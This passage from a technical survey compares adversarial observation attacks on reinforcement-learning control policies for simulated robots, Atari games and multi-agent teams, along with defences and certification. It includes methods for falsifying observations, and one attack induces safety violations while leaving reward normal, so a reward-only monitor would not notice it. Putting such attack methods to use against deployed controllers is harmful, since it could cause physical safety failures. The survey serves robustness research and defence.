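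The results for the direct learned attacker give little support to the claim. Its gap is larger than for ordinary PPO in only two of the eight SA-PPO and ATLA cases (SA-PPO on Walker2d and ATLA on Hopper). This is not surprising for ATLA, whose policies were trained against the same kind of attacker.

The full results of Zhang and colleagues cover seven kinds of victim on four robots, or 28 rows. Robust Sarsa was stronger than the direct learned attacker in five of them, four of which involve ATLA victims:

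| Victim | Robust Sarsa | Direct learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO with memory | 1,259 | 1,523 |
| Walker2d, ATLA with memory | 3,219 | 3,463 |
| Walker2d, ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,239 | 3,663 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA without memory | 2,170 | 2,709 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 4,806 | 5,058 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. But even a tie is a poor result for the direct learned attacker, because it had several times as many attempts as Robust Sarsa.

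Pattanaik and colleagues developed an older defence that trained policies on observations falsified by the critic attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, the gap between Robust Sarsa and the direct learned attacker was much larger than for ordinary PPO on Hopper (928), Walker2d (980) and Ant (1,961), and almost the same on HalfCheetah. Under the learned attacker, these policies earned less reward than ordinary ones on Hopper (291 compared with 636) and Walker2d (733 compared with 1,086), but more on HalfCheetah (447 compared with −660) and Ant (−672 compared with −872). Training against a weak gradient attack therefore gave no reliable protection from a strong attacker.

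### Robust policies on Atari

Sun and colleagues attacked SA-DQN and RADIAL policies that the methods' inventors had released. RADIAL-A3C applies RADIAL to A3C. Every attack used 30 small gradient steps, because a single step rarely changed a robust policy's move. PA-AD also used 30 steps to carry out its director's choices. Each return is an average over 50 episodes:

| Victim and game | ε | No attack | Strongest heuristic | PA-AD |
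|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 40,422 (MinBest) | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,233 (momentum) | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 39,102 | 40,572 (critic) | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 9,808 (MinBest) | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,060 | 988 (momentum) | 999 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 460 (momentum) | 397 |
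| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 30,854 | 30,838 (critic) | 30,550 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 29,936 (momentum) | 29,768 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 1/255 | 847 | 847 (MinBest) | 848 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 644 (MinBest) | 620 |

PA-AD was clearly stronger than the best heuristic in only one of the ten rows, RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner with the larger budget. Even there, MinBest had already cut the return by three quarters. The choice of heuristic mattered more, since the critic attack left the same victim with 39,866 points, MinBest with momentum left it with 35,598, and random noise did more damage than either.

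RADIAL-A3C on RoadRunner lost almost none of its return under any attack, although its clean return was a third lower than SA-DQN's. So in most rows, a policy that had withstood the gradient attacks also withstood PA-AD.

These victims play simplified versions of the games. They see one frame at a time instead of four, and SA-DQN chooses from six moves instead of as many as 18. Both changes make robust training easier. Sun and colleagues therefore trained A2C policies on the full version of BankHeist with several defences. MinBest was the strongest heuristic against all of them:

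| Training | No attack | MinBest, 1/255 | PA-AD, 1/255 | MinBest, 3/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,228 | 972 | 436 | 697 | 284 |
| Against MinBest | 948 | 927 | 704 | 813 | 521 |
| Against MAD | 743 | 702 | 529 | 638 | 403 |
| SA penalty | 1,029 | 902 | 836 | 786 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 957 | 862 | 842 | 757 |

Here PA-AD's lead over MinBest is smaller on robustly trained policies. At 1/255, PA-AD beat MinBest by 536 points on the ordinary policy and by 66 on the one with the SA penalty. The policy trained against MinBest comes closest to the pattern on the robots, losing 21 points to MinBest but 244 to PA-AD. On images, the direct learned attacker was again weaker than MinBest against every policy, including the robustly trained ones.

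### What certification guarantees

Convex relaxation can also prove that an attack will fail. If the lowest possible Q-value of the preferred move is higher than the highest possible Q-value of every other move, no observation within the budget can change the victim's choice, and that step is called *certified*.

If every step of an episode is certified and the victim always takes its highest-scoring move, no attack within the budget can change the episode. This guarantee, which experiments with attacks cannot give, extends to trained attackers that have not been invented yet.

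The guarantees for Pong and RoadRunner described earlier are of this kind. With the same budget of 1/255, Sun and colleagues report that SA-DQN has a certification rate of 100% on Freeway and over 98% on BankHeist. The high rate on BankHeist explains why none of their attacks lowered the average return there by more than four points.

Certifying 98% of steps does not guarantee the return. An attacker might change the victim's move at one of the remaining steps, which could lead to situations that never arose in the certified episodes. An uncertified step is not necessarily vulnerable, because the calculated limits are wider than the true range. On RoadRunner, about half of the steps had no certificate, but PA-AD lowered the return by only 17%.

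Certification also does not show that a policy plays well, since a policy that ignores its observations would have every step certified. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) reports a similar case in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. The paper's WocaR policy for a budget of 15/255 always moved forward and scored 21.6 points under every attack.

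A certificate for one trained network also does not apply to another. Sun and Zheng's SA-DQN victim on Freeway fell from 30 points to 20.1 under PA-AD with a budget of 1/255. A fully certified network could not have lost any points, so their victim must have differed from the certified one in its training or its version of the game.

### Allowing for false observations

SA-DQN and RADIAL policies still treat the observation as if it were true. Sun and Zheng train a policy that allows for an attack when it chooses its action. Given an observation ŝ, it picks

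argmax over a of min Q(s̄, a),

where the minimum runs over every state s̄ that could have produced ŝ within the budget. Suppose a walker's observation fits two possible states. Swinging the leg has a Q-value of 2,000 in one and 150 in the other, while a shorter step has Q-values of 1,600 and 1,500. The policy takes the shorter step, because its worst case is better.

This rule becomes too cautious when there are many possible states. The policy therefore keeps a *belief*, a list of states that might be the true one. After each action, it updates the list to include only states that could follow from those previously on it and that fit the new observation. In practice, a recurrent neural network estimates this list.

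For Atari, Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It learns from unaltered game frames and turns each falsified frame into several plausible clean ones, which serve as the belief. They call this version DP-DQN. Here are its results on Freeway, averaged over ten episodes, with a critic attack that uses repeated gradient steps:

| Victim | No attack | Critic, 3/255 | MinBest, 3/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 | PA-AD, 15/255 |
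|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 30 | 30 | 18.3 | 9.5 | 0 |
| WocaR | 31.2 | 31.4 | 19.8 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN | 28.8 | 29 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 28.8 |

At 3/255, the critic attack did no damage to SA-DQN or WocaR, while MinBest reduced their returns by more than a third and PA-AD by more than half. The ordinary victim shows no gap between PA-AD and the gradient attacks, because the gradient attacks had already reduced its return to zero.

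DP-DQN withstood all three attacks, even with a budget of 15/255, although its policy was trained for a budget of only 1/255. In exchange, its clean return was slightly lower. On Pong with a budget of 15/255, PA-AD reduced SA-DQN's score to −20, close to the minimum of −21, while DP-DQN still scored 19.3.

Most of the defense's robustness on Pong came from the diffusion model. Under PA-AD with the same budget, the agent scored −21 with cautious action choice alone and 18.8 with the diffusion model alone. In a small gridworld, where the observations are coordinates instead of images, both parts mattered. Under the critic attack, the agent scored −71 with cautious action choice alone, 45.7 with the belief alone, and 176 with both.

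In the same gridworld, SA-DQN did badly even without an attack, averaging 20.8 points compared with 156.5 for ordinary DQN. PA-AD with the smaller budget lowered SA-DQN's average to −97.5, whereas it was 46 under the critic attack and −5.8 under MinBest. Returns varied widely over the ten episodes, but the difference between PA-AD and the two heuristics is large enough to take seriously.

Sun and Zheng leave open whether an attacker could deliberately mislead the belief. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets past DP-DQN in another way, by dropping the limit on how much each pixel may change. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model of its own to generate a realistic but false frame, and uses the gradient of the victim's Q-function to steer that frame towards one that induces a bad action. In a driving simulator,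 SHIFT can remove the pedestrians at a crossing from the frame.

On Freeway, the critic attack, MinBest and PA-AD with a budget of 15/255 all left DP-DQN with about 29 points. The more damaging version of SHIFT left it with 10.6 and, on Pong, made it lose every game by the maximum of 21 points. PA-AD changed DP-DQN's move on 10% of Freeway frames, compared with 51% for SHIFT. SHIFT uses the same objective as the critic attack and has no attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so its advantage comes from the wider choice of images rather than from planning.

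### The large tests of 2026

Andam and colleagues retested robust training methods on three robots, with 2,328 attackers against each victim: 432 versions of Robust Sarsa, 600 direct learned attackers and 1,296 versions of PA-AD. They also introduced a defence called Advis, which estimates the return under attack from ordinary training episodes. It gives each episode a weight, the product over its steps of

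π_wc(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

where π_old is the policy that collected the episode and π_wc is the worst that an attacker could make of the current policy, calculated by convex relaxation. If an attack could lower the probability of a leg swing from 0.9 to 0.6, that step contributes a factor of two thirds. Episodes that would be unlikely under attack therefore count for less. Training then raises the estimated return under attack or brings it closer to the clean return.

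In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam and colleagues tested further defences in the same way. Some add the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR. Others, called RaC ("robustness as a constraint"), adjust the weight of the penalty during training. RaC-SA and RaC-RADIAL raise the weight when the estimated drop in return exceeds a chosen share of the clean return, such as 20%, and lower it when the drop is smaller. RaC-Mono is instead designed to keep the worst-case return from falling from one update to the next.

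The table combines results from both papers. In each cell, the first number is the return under the strongest version of Robust Sarsa, and the second is the return under the strongest learned attacker of either kind. ATLA here has no memory and no SA penalty.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 3,796 / 3,797 | 1,363 / 1,129 | 803 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,028 / 4,033 | 859 / 888 | 543 / 792 |
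| WocaR | 401 / −89 | 596 / 727 | 185 / 257 |
| ATLA | 974 / 343 | 869 / 896 | 222 / 379 |
| PA-ATLA | 2,577 / 1,934 | 615 / 772 | 1,624 / 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,119 / 4,111 | 1,613 / 1,569 | 3,190 / 2,155 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 4,614 / 4,620 | 1,057 / 1,054 | 4,134 / 3,977 |
| WocaR with SA penalty | 4,397 / 4,458 | 1,151 / 1,218 | 4,444 / 4,466 |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 / 4,818 | 1,227 / 1,074 | 4,858 / 3,866 |
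| RaC-RADIAL | 4,681 / 3,728 | 1,526 / 1,487 | 4,849 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 / 4,698 | 1,157 / 1,217 | 2,667 / 1,603 |

Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack on 17 of these 33 victims, the direct learned attacker on 12 and PA-AD on four. On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa cut the PA-ATLA victim's return to 1,624, while neither learned attacker lowered it below 3,700. In Sun and colleagues' results, by contrast, PA-AD was the strongest attack on 11 of 12 robust victims.

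Two differences between the tests probably explain part of this. Andam and colleagues tried 432 settings for Robust Sarsa, compared with 30 in the earlier work, which gave their heuristic a much better chance of finding a weakness. They also left Ant, the robot on which PA-AD had its largest lead, out of their main comparisons. The victims differed too. Under Robust Sarsa, the SA-trained walker from the earlier tests still scored 3,808 points, while the new one scored only 803 despite a higher clean return.

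Some of the new victims withstood every attack in the test. RADIAL on HalfCheetah lost only 26 of its 4,054 points to the strongest attack, and RaC-SA lost 181 of 4,983. Adding the SA penalty to WocaR raised its lowest return from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. No defence did nearly as well on Hopper, where even the best victim fell below 1,600.

A learned attacker lowered the scores of four victims by roughly 1,000 points more than Robust Sarsa did: Advis, RaC-SA and RaC-Mono on Walker2d, and RaC-RADIAL on HalfCheetah. This difference is enough to change which defence looks better. On HalfCheetah, RaC-RADIAL scored about 650 points higher than plain RADIAL under Robust Sarsa, but about 310 points lower under the direct learned attacker.

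## Why do trained attackers find damage that the heuristics miss?

Most heuristics choose a perturbation for its effect on the victim's next action, while a trained attacker chooses it for its effect on the reward that follows, which also depends on the attacker's own later perturbations. These two criteria can lead to opposite choices. It is hard to say how much of the published gap in damage this explains, because trained attackers and heuristics also differ in how they search and which actions they aim for.

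### A two-step example

This example follows a proof by Sun and colleagues, with invented numbers in place of their symbols. In state 1, action A leads to state 2 with no reward, and action B ends the episode with a reward of 6. In state 2, both actions end the episode, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted.

The victim picks A with probability 0.7 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. By falsifying the observation, the attacker can shift these probabilities by up to 0.2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2.

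Without an attack:

- State 2 is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.
- State 1 is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4.

A is the better action in both states, since it leads to 8 rather than 6 in state 1 and pays 10 rather than 0 in state 2. MinBest therefore makes A as unlikely as possible, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3:

- State 2 is now worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.
- State 1 is now worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5.

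But now that the attacker has spoiled state 2, A is the worse action in state 1, because it leads to 3 while B pays 6. The attacker does better by making A more likely in state 1, with a probability of 0.9, and still lowering it to 0.3 in state 2:

- State 1 is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3.

MinBest's perturbation in state 1 helps the victim. If the attacker attacked only state 2, the victim would average 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9, less than the 4.5 it gets under MinBest.

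The reversal depends on how large a shift the attacker can make in state 2. A shift of x lowers the state's value to 8 − 10x, which is below 6 only if x is more than 0.2. With a shift of 0.1, state 2 would still be worth 7, and MinBest would be the best possible attack, with a return of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5.

A trained attacker can discover the reversal from experience. Early in training, it has not yet learned to attack effectively in state 2, so episodes that pass through state 2 earn the victim about 8. The attacker therefore first learns to make A less likely in state 1, as MinBest does. At least half of the episodes still reach state 2, where the attacker gradually learns to make B more likely. Those episodes then earn the victim only about 3, so the attacker learns to send the victim there more often. In a larger task, the attacker's early behavior may keep the victim away from states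 where a later attack would work, which gives the attacker few chances to learn about them.

### What the proofs establish

Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an *optimal formulation* if, for every environment, victim and budget, every solution to its objective is a strongest possible attack. A single counterexample therefore shows that an attack's formulation is not optimal.

In the environment above, with suitable rewards, none of MinBest's solutions is a strongest attack. For the critic attack and MAD, Sun and colleagues prove the weaker result that at least one solution is not a strongest attack in some environment.

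MAD, for example, can miss the more damaging choice. If it measures the change in behaviour by the total probability that moves between actions, as in the proof, then lowering the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.5 in state 1 counts as much as raising it to 0.9. Both are solutions, so MAD may pick either one and leave the victim with 4.5 or 3.3.

An attack that only maximizes the probability of the worst action can also miss damage, because it ignores which action loses probability. Suppose three actions have returns of 10, 6 and 0, and the attacker can move 0.2 of the victim's probability onto the action with return 0. Taking it from the action with return 6 lowers the victim's expected return by 1.2, while taking it from the action with return 10 lowers it by 2. The attack's objective scores both options equally, even if the attacker has identified the worst action correctly.

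Qiaoben and colleagues give a different kind of counterexample. In their gridworld, the best route ends in a reward of +1 and the worst in −1, but both routes pass through the same cell and move right from it, so an attack that pushes the victim off its preferred move at every step cannot take it along the worst route. Allowing the attacker to skip steps solves this problem, but it is not enough in another gridworld, where the worst route needs one particular wrong move and the attack can only produce the victim's usual move or whichever wrong move scores highest on the attack's objective.

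These proofs show that the heuristics can fail, but not how often or by how much they fail on robots or Atari games. In the two-step example, MinBest falls short of the best attack by 2 × 0.2 × (6 − 3) = 1.2 points. If B's reward in state 1 were 3.1 instead of 6, the shortfall would be only 0.04. Sun and colleagues themselves note that heuristics often reduce the reward effectively.

An optimal formulation does not guarantee a strong attack either. Although its formulation is optimal, the direct learned attacker did less damage than MinBest against all 13 ordinary Atari victims described earlier.

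### Values that ignore later attacks

The critic attack does no better in the two-step example, because it relies on the victim's normal Q-values, which are accurate only if the attack stops after the current step. In state 1, the Q-value of A is 8, but A is worth only 3 if the attack continues in state 2. The critic attack therefore makes the same choices as MinBest and leaves the victim with 4.5.

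Qiaoben and colleagues call this the *pessimistic assumption* because it means expecting the attack to barely affect the victim's later performance. Robust Sarsa's newly trained critic has the same fault.

An attacker could correct the values by retraining the critic on attacked episodes. In the example:

1. The original critic values A at 8 and B at 6 in state 1, so the attacker makes A less likely in both states.
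2. The attacker runs the victim under this attack and retrains the critic. In state 1, A is now worth 3 and B is still worth 6.
3. The attacker switches to making A more likely in state 1, and the return falls to 3.3. Further rounds change nothing.

This procedure is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, so a critic attack that fully corrects its values this way becomes a trained attacker.

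The same fault might explain why Robust Sarsa brought HalfCheetah and Ant almost to a halt, while the learned attackers made them run backwards. One slightly wrong torque barely lowers the return if the victim recovers at the next step, so an attacker guided by the normal Q-values has little reason to choose it. But a thousand such torques in a row may reverse the robot's direction. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

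On Ant, PA-AD's lead over Robust Sarsa was larger for robustly trained policies (SA-PPO and ATLA) than for ordinary ones. This is the opposite of what the two-step example would suggest, since robust training reduces the attacker's control over later actions, and looking ahead matters less when the attacker has less of that control. The reason may be that an attacker with little influence at each step needs to coordinate many small changes to do serious damage.

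### Learn a harmful policy, then imitate it

The two-stage attack of Qiaoben and colleagues makes the opposite assumption about the future. It steers the victim towards a deceptive policy π⁻, which has learned to earn as little reward as possible, by using gradients to find an observation ŝ that minimises

D_KL(π(· | ŝ) ‖ π⁻(· | s)),

the difference between the victim's behaviour on the false observation and the deceptive policy's behaviour in the true state.

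This relies on what Qiaoben and colleagues call the *optimistic assumption*, that a victim under attack will do about as badly as the worst possible policy. In the two-step example, the worst policy takes A in state 1 and B in state 2 and earns nothing. Pushing the victim towards these choices gives it a return of 3.3, the lowest the attacker can achieve.

This fails if the attacker has too little control over state 2. The table compares the original example with a version in which the attacker can shift the probabilities there by only 0.1:

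| Attack | Return, shift of 0.5 in state 2 | Return, shift of 0.1 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| MinBest or critic attack | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Two-stage attack | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| Best possible attack | 3.3 | 6.5 |

With the smaller shift, the two-stage attack sends the victim to state 2, but the victim usually picks the action with a reward of 10 there. The critic attack underestimates what the attacker can do later, while the two-stage attack overestimates it. A trained attacker doesn't have to assume how much it can do later, because it learns from the effects of its own perturbations.

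Qiaoben and colleagues prove that the two-stage attack beats any given weaker attack if the victim imitates the deceptive policy closely enough. Their bound on the victim's return adds a penalty for imperfect imitation, and with γ = 0.99 one term of this penalty is multiplied by nearly 20,000. The guarantee therefore requires almost perfect imitation, which a small budget may not allow.

In practice, the attack was often stronger than the heuristics without such a guarantee. It beat MAD on all four simulated robots in the results given earlier. The Atari results also show how much depends on the gradient search. For MAD and the critic attack, the table gives the stronger of a one-step and a ten-step version:

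| Victim and game | No attack | MAD | Critic attack | Two-stage, one step | Two-stage, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Space Invaders | 509 | 111 | 96 | 47 | 0 |
| DQN, BeamRider | 2,252 | 451 | 134 | 308 | 7 |
| A2C, Qbert | 13,564 | 156 | 168 | 47 | 301 |
| A2C, BeamRider | 15,222 | 529 | 208 | 455 | 188 |
| PPO, Space Invaders | 952 | 172 | not run | 173 | 166 |

On BeamRider, the two-stage attack on the DQN victim was weaker than the critic attack with one gradient step, but with ten steps it left the victim with almost no reward. On Qbert, the extra steps made the attack much weaker. A good target is therefore not enough if the search cannot find an observation that produces it. Each figure is an average over only five episodes, so the small differences in the last two rows mean little.

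### A strong attack without a trained attacker

An experiment in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) partly separates the effect of learning from the other differences between attacks. It tests attacks on ordinary policies in a continuous version of a gridworld. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 square in steps of 0.5 and observes its position as two numbers. It has to reach a patch of gold while avoiding two bombs and a barrier. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

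The attacker can shift each coordinate of the reported position by up to 0.25. Venkatesh and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the shift:

- **Gradient steps.** Ten projected gradient steps lower the Q-value of the action that the victim prefers in the true state, which is a form of MinBest.
- **A trained attacker.** A DQN attacker trains for 40,000 steps against each victim and chooses from a 5 × 5 grid of possible shifts.
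- **A search.** The attacker considers 32 false positions, checks which action the victim would take in response to each, and picks the one whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state.

The search has the same objective as the critic attack, but it tries candidates instead of following a gradient. Venkatesh and colleagues also ran a search and a trained attacker on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. Here are the average returns of the ordinary policies, over ten trained victims in the gridworld and five on CartPole:

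| Attack | Continuous gridworld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.08 | 500.0 |
| Random noise | 4.34 | 290.9 |
| Ten gradient steps | 4.06 | not run |
| Trained attacker | −18.12 | 300.2 |
| Search over 32 candidates | −20.75 | 300.1 |

In the gridworld, the trained attacker outperformed the gradient attack by about 22 points. The search closed that gap without a trained attacker, so the gap alone doesn't show that learning was responsible. The search's 2.6-point lead over the trained attacker is small, given that results varied across victims with a standard deviation of about 9.

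The search still relies on learning, because it uses Q-values that the victim learned in training. Those values already contain information about where the gold and the bombs are, which the trained attacker had to learn from the rewards. Training an attacker may therefore add little if the tester has access to an accurate Q-function. Otherwise, the tester needs some way to learn the consequences of each action.

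The experiment does not show whether the gradient attack failed because of its objective or its search, since the 32-candidate attack changes both. The gradient attack changed the victim's preferred action in 28% of the states visited, but the return hardly moved, so most of these changes must have been harmless, which suggests a problem with the objective. The attack also found an action change in only 47% of the states where a coarse grid of false positions contained one, so the search was poor as well. Running the gradient steps with the critic objective, and the 32-candidate search with the MinBest objective, would separate the two causes.

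On CartPole, however, the search and the trained attacker did no more damage on average than random noise, although both were guided by some measure of harm. Results also varied widely between victims. The trained attacker left one victim with a return of 26, compared with 152 under noise and 259 under the search. It left another with 406, compared with 116 under noise and 62 under the search.

The reward was part of the difficulty, because a good policy keeps the pole up for a long time and an attacker may see few or no failures to learn from. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore rewarded the CartPole attacker in the table for tilting the pole and moving the cart off centre, instead of giving it the negative of the victim's reward.

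### Damage that trained attackers missed

Venkatesh and colleagues also tested trained attackers on an ordinary 5 × 5 grid. Some of the victims used Sun and Zheng's defence, which keeps a list of possible true positions and chooses the action whose worst-case outcome is best. DQN attackers given only the agent's true position left these victims with an average return of −159. Attackers also given the list lowered it to −435. A trained attacker can therefore learn to exploit a victim's memory if it has access to the memory's contents.

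Even so, against 268 of the 500 victims, reporting the true position at every step lowered the return more than any of the 21 trained attackers did, although each attacker could have chosen to do this. The defence is so cautious on this small grid that, without an attack, about 70% of the episodes in a smaller sample ran to the 1,000-step limit. False reports shortened the list of possible positions, which probably helped the victims make progress.

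Venkatesh and colleagues trained the attackers against only three versions of each type of victim and reused them on all the others. Attackers trained separately against each victim might have found the better strategy. Still, the result shows that an attacker trained on the return can miss a better strategy even when it requires no planning.

### Choosing the target on Atari

The gridworld result does not carry over directly to Atari, where the value-based objective did poorly. Sun and colleagues tested the critic attack on seven ordinary DQN victims, and it did less damage than MinBest on all but the RoadRunner victim, even though it took ten gradient steps and MinBest took one. The critic attack left the Boxing victim with 88 points, compared with 53 under MinBest, and the Pong victim with 14, compared with −10.

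There are two likely reasons. The budgets in these tests are tiny, so an attacker may be able to push the victim off its preferred move without being able to force a particular bad one. The victim's Q-values may also be unreliable for moves it rarely makes. In the gridworld, the search could check the victim's response to every candidate, so it never used its perturbation to target an action it could not induce.

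PA-AD also pushes the victim toward particular actions, but it learns which actions to target. It did more damage than MinBest and the critic attack on all seven victims.

This comparison comes closer to isolating the choice of target, because PA-AD and MinBest both use a single gradient sign step. Learning the target from experience seems to have helped PA-AD here. Its advantage over MinBest does not come from a more thorough search at each step, or simply from aiming for a bad move, since the critic attack also does that. The results do not show how much of the benefit came from planning ahead and how much from avoiding unreachable targets.

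### Attacks on safety limits

Two studies from 2026 used attack objectives aimed at a different kind of harm, which was making the victim break a limit it had been trained to respect while earning reward, such as a maximum speed or a boundary. Both measure damage by a *safety cost*, which counts violations, so a higher cost means a stronger attack. Neither study trained an attacker against the victim, so their results help show what changing the objective can do alone.

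#### Guided by demonstrations

The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* has no access to the victim's network. It starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and uses them, along with its own practice on the task, to build three models:

- a score ĉ, trained towards −1 on observations from the safe recordings and +1 on those from a policy that is still learning the task;
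- a stand-in policy π̂, which is that learning policy at the end of its training;
- a model f that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.

At each step, it looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

ĉ(f(o, π̂(o + δ))),

where o is the true observation. In words, it predicts what the stand-in would do if it saw the false observation, where that action would lead from the true one, and how unlike safe behaviour the result would be. It takes 25 small gradient steps through its own models and passes the resulting observation to the real victim.

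An ablation tested how much the score matters. The experimenters kept the rest of the attack the same but retrained the score on shuffled labels, so that it no longer distinguished safe behaviour from unsafe. In this test, both versions used the victim's own gradients. Each safety cost is an average over 20 episodes:

| Attack, ε = 0.10 | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
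| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Shuffled score | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Learned score | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

The attacks in the last two rows used the same search, budget and access, so the difference comes from the objective. On DroneRun, following gradients towards a meaningless objective did less damage than random noise, while using the learned score as the objective did twice as much damage as noise.

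The comparison with MAD used a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The experimenters computed MAD's gradients on the stand-in policy, which gave it the same access as the demonstration-guided attack. The demonstration-guided attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while two versions of MAD did so in 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 runs. Random noise did so in none of its five runs.

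The difference disappeared when both kinds of attack could use the victim's own gradients. The demonstration-guided attack and the one version of MAD tested this way each drove the robot off the track in 5 of 5 runs, with almost the same safety cost. MAD therefore lost far more of its effectiveness than the demonstration-guided attack when it had to use a stand-in policy's gradients. One possible reason is that a perturbation aimed at a dangerous outcome is more likely to push both policies in the same direction than one that merely changes the stand-in's action. There were few runs, and the experimenters ran the attacks in blocks over several sessions instead of alternating them, so changes in the robot or track could account for some of the difference.

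#### Several agents at once

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams of agents that share a task. The attacker can falsify the observations of some agents but not others, and the unattacked agents may compensate for their teammates' mistakes. The *MinMax* attack chooses target actions for the attacked agents that solve

max over a_M of min over ν of Q(s, a_M, a_U + ν),

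where a_M is the actions of the attacked agents, a_U is the normal actions of the others, and ν is a small adjustment by those others. In the version considered here, Q is the expected future safety cost. The attacker thus looks for actions that remain dangerous even if the rest of the team responds as well as it can. It then uses gradients to find false observations that bring the attacked agents close to their targets.

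This approach accounts for how other agents might react, but not for the attacker's own future perturbations. Its Q-function still describes the normal policies, so the approach has the same fault as the critic attack in the two-step example.

The table gives the safety costs on a task in which six agents control simulated robot hands, with the attacker falsifying the observations of three. The max-cost attack uses the same kind of critic but ignores the other agents' response:

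| Victim's training method | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Max-cost attack | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.8 |

The contrast with MAD is clearest for MAPPO-Lag, where changing the agents' actions as much as possible caused no violations but aiming for dangerous actions caused many. Most of the increase came from using the safety critic, since the max-cost attack already reached a cost of 18.6. Accounting for the other agents' response added 2.8 to 7.2 to the cost, which is less than the standard deviation in every row.

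For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise caused about as many violations as MinMax, but the two affected the reward differently. Noise lowered the HASAC-Lag team's reward from 542.7 to 501.9, while MinMax left it slightly higher than normal, at 552.4. An operator who monitored only the reward might notice the noise but would see nothing wrong under MinMax.

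## What does it cost to train an attacker?

A reinforcement-learned attacker has to train against the victim, which takes environment steps, computing time and continuous access. Most attempts produce a poor attacker, so a tester has to train many and keep the best. In the published tests on simulated robots, this repetition uses most of these resources, while gradient attacks need little or no repetition.

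### One attacker

Sun and colleagues trained each of their robot attackers for 2 million steps, or 5 million on Ant. Zhang and colleagues had trained the ordinary victims for 2 million steps on the smaller robots and 10 million on Ant. The hours in the table are averages on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card made for gaming:

| | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to train the ordinary victim | 2 million | 2 million | 10 million |
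| Steps to train one attacker | 2 million | 2 million | 5 million |
| Hours, direct learned attacker | 1.92 | 1.76 | 4.88 |
| Hours, PA-AD | 1.46 | 1.40 | 3.76 |

On the smaller robots, one attacker therefore needs about as much training as the victim did. The amounts are also similar on Atari, where the DQN victims trained for 6 million frames and their attackers for 5 million, while the A2C victims and their attackers each trained for 10 million.

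PA-AD took 20% to 24% less time than the direct learned attacker for the same number of steps, even though it computes an extra gradient at every step. Sun and colleagues attribute this to network size, since the direct attacker has to output a change to every reading. Their timings give little support for this, because the direct attacker took almost as long on Walker2d, where it outputs 17 numbers (0.96 hours per million steps), as on Ant, where it outputs 111 (0.98 hours).

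A more thorough gradient search would make PA-AD slower. Against robustly trained Atari victims, it needed 30 gradient steps per frame instead of one. At that rate, a run of 5 million frames involves 150 million gradient computations.

Before its director has learned anything, PA-AD works roughly like MAD, whereas the direct learned attacker starts out no better than random noise. In training curves for Ant, averaged over ten runs, PA-AD began with a much lower victim return and improved faster.

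### Training many attackers

A tester who trains an attacker with PPO has to choose settings such as the learning rates of the attacker's two networks, the clipping threshold, and the size of an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the attacker for keeping its choices varied. Good values differ between victims, and the only way to find them is to train attackers and see how well they perform.

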